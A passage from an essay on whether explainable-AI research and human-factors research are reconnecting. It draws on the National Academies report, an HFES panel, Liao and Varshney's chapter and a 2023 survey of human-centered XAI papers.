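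The 2022 National Academies report on human-AI teaming gave this view official backing by treating explanation as one part of what operators need to see. But it mostly brought explanation into human factors, rather than human factors to AI researchers. The committee members were largely human-factors specialists, including Endsley, John Lee and Emilie Roth, and they were advising the US military on research. A doctoral student preparing a NeurIPS paper has very little reason to read the report, unlike a program manager at an Air Force laboratory.

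The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the profession's main American body, had just formed a technical group on human, AI and robot teaming when its members met in 2020. *Human, AI, Robot Teaming and the Future of Work* (Chiou, Holder and colleagues, 2020) records a panel that presented the group's aims. The panelists came from Uber's air-taxi project, the Army's research laboratory, the RAND Corporation and Arizona State University, and none was introduced as a developer of explanation methods. But some had been reading explainable AI research. Igor Dolgov, Uber's lead human-factors engineer for the project, cited Gunning's description of the DARPA program when he wrote that opaque deep-learning models would need additional tools before anyone used them where lives depend on them. He also cautioned that in his own experiments, people trusted an automated aid less and performed worse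 when transparency revealed its errors.

Chiou and colleagues explained why the two sides find it hard to work together. Human-factors researchers can describe a good teammate, but usually in words, and engineers need quantities they can put into a control system. The engineers' formal models, in turn, often treat the person as a black box at the end of the process.

### What the human-centered papers cite

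Liao and Varshney's chapter shows most clearly which literature human-centered researchers draw on, because they wrote it partly to recommend theories to others. They use two ideas that are central to human factors, the mental model and appropriate reliance. They cite Donald Norman's book on design for the first and nobody for the second. They do not cite Lee and See's review or any work on supervisory control or situation awareness. They take their theory from psychologists who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, from Miller's survey, from philosophers of conversation, from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people manage the impressions they make, and from information science.

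These are good choices for many purposes. The theory of fast and slow thinking, for instance, accounts for why people skim explanations, and it has led to designs that make them decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. But most of this work is about how people take in an explanation they are already looking at, and little of it deals with people who should be looking at the screen but aren't.

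One chapter is a small sample. Suffian, Stepin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offer a larger one. They searched four databases for work from 2018 to the middle of May 2023 and found 327 papers. They removed 89 duplicates and read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 238, which left 82 to read in full. Of these they kept 63, and they added 12 that they had found through reference lists and colleagues, for a total of 75. (Their printed search terms would match any abstract on explainable AI that contains the word "develop", and there must have been thousands of those by 2023. The search they actually ran was probably narrower.)

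The survey does not record which fields its papers cite, so it can't settle whether explainable AI and human factors have reconnected. Its map of author keywords includes "user-centered design", "usability", "fairness" and "human-AI interaction", but not human factors, situation awareness, supervisory control or workload. One keyword, air traffic management, is a classic human-factors topic, and the survey also covers one paper on autonomous ships and another on intelligent vehicles. Human-factors concerns seem to enter through the application, when the people who need the explanation are supervising moving vehicles.

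The papers' aims support the same conclusion. Suffian and colleagues could identify an objective in 55 of the 75 papers. Fifteen aimed at user satisfaction, nine at better human-AI collaboration or task performance, and one at safety.

Psychology has had more influence. Of the 49 papers that worked on a specific task, 31 used counterfactual explanations, alone or with feature scores. A counterfactual answers the kind of contrastive question that Miller stressed in his survey, and Liao and Varshney credit the survey with inspiring much of this work. The share probably overstates how common counterfactuals are in the field, because "counterfactual explanation" was one of the search terms. But it is evidence that a finding about people changed the algorithms researchers wrote, and no one has shown the same for situation awareness.

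The survey's findings on testing are the least encouraging. Suffian and colleagues listed only four of the 75 papers, about 5%, at the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, tests in a real application, even though the papers were selected for being human-centered. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they put all 27 papers whose main contribution was a user study or interviews at the middle level. In one of these, teachers assessed explanations meant for designing courses, and teachers are the intended users. But even if a third of the 27 belonged at the top level, the total there would be only 13.

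### Closing or not

People who know both fields disagree about whether the two are reconnecting, and some have held both views. In 2021 Mueller and colleagues wrote that lessons from psychology remained "overshadowed by algorithm-centered approaches". Two years later Hoffman and colleagues, a group that included Mueller, wrote that explainable-AI researchers were escaping their early assumptions. They pointed to newer systems in which the user can also advise the program instead of just receiving an explanation, but added that this basic idea needed much more work.

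The optimists can also point to the growing number of human-centered papers. Suffian and colleagues found five from 2018 and six from 2019, then a steady increase and a sharp rise in 2022. But they noted that this growth was not exponential, whereas earlier researchers had found exponential growth in explainable AI as a whole. If the rest of the field grew faster, the human-centered share could have shrunk while the number of papers rose.

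There is little sign of change at the machine-learning conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the share of papers with user studies stayed low from 2023 to 2025, though their figures don't show what those studies measured. A handful of experiments from 2026, such as those on drone operators' reliance and on revealing an AI's prediction and its explanation in stages, address questions that Lee and See would have recognized. Human-factors ideas are therefore reaching some individual researchers, but they seem to reach reviewers much later.

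Evidence from products is even thinner. Liao and Varshney wrote in 2022 that successful examples in real applications were relatively scarce, despite the many algorithms and toolkits available. Chatbots now commonly show links to their sources and summaries of their reasoning, which answer some of the questions in Liao's question bank, but companies seldom publish how they chose these features or whether users check the links. Ehsan says that a few leading AI teams, which he does not name, now explicitly critique each product after releasing it, and that this has improved their explanations. He also warns that no method will help a team whose company rewards it for speed, which is much the same obstacle that kept AI researchers from spending a night in the emergency department.
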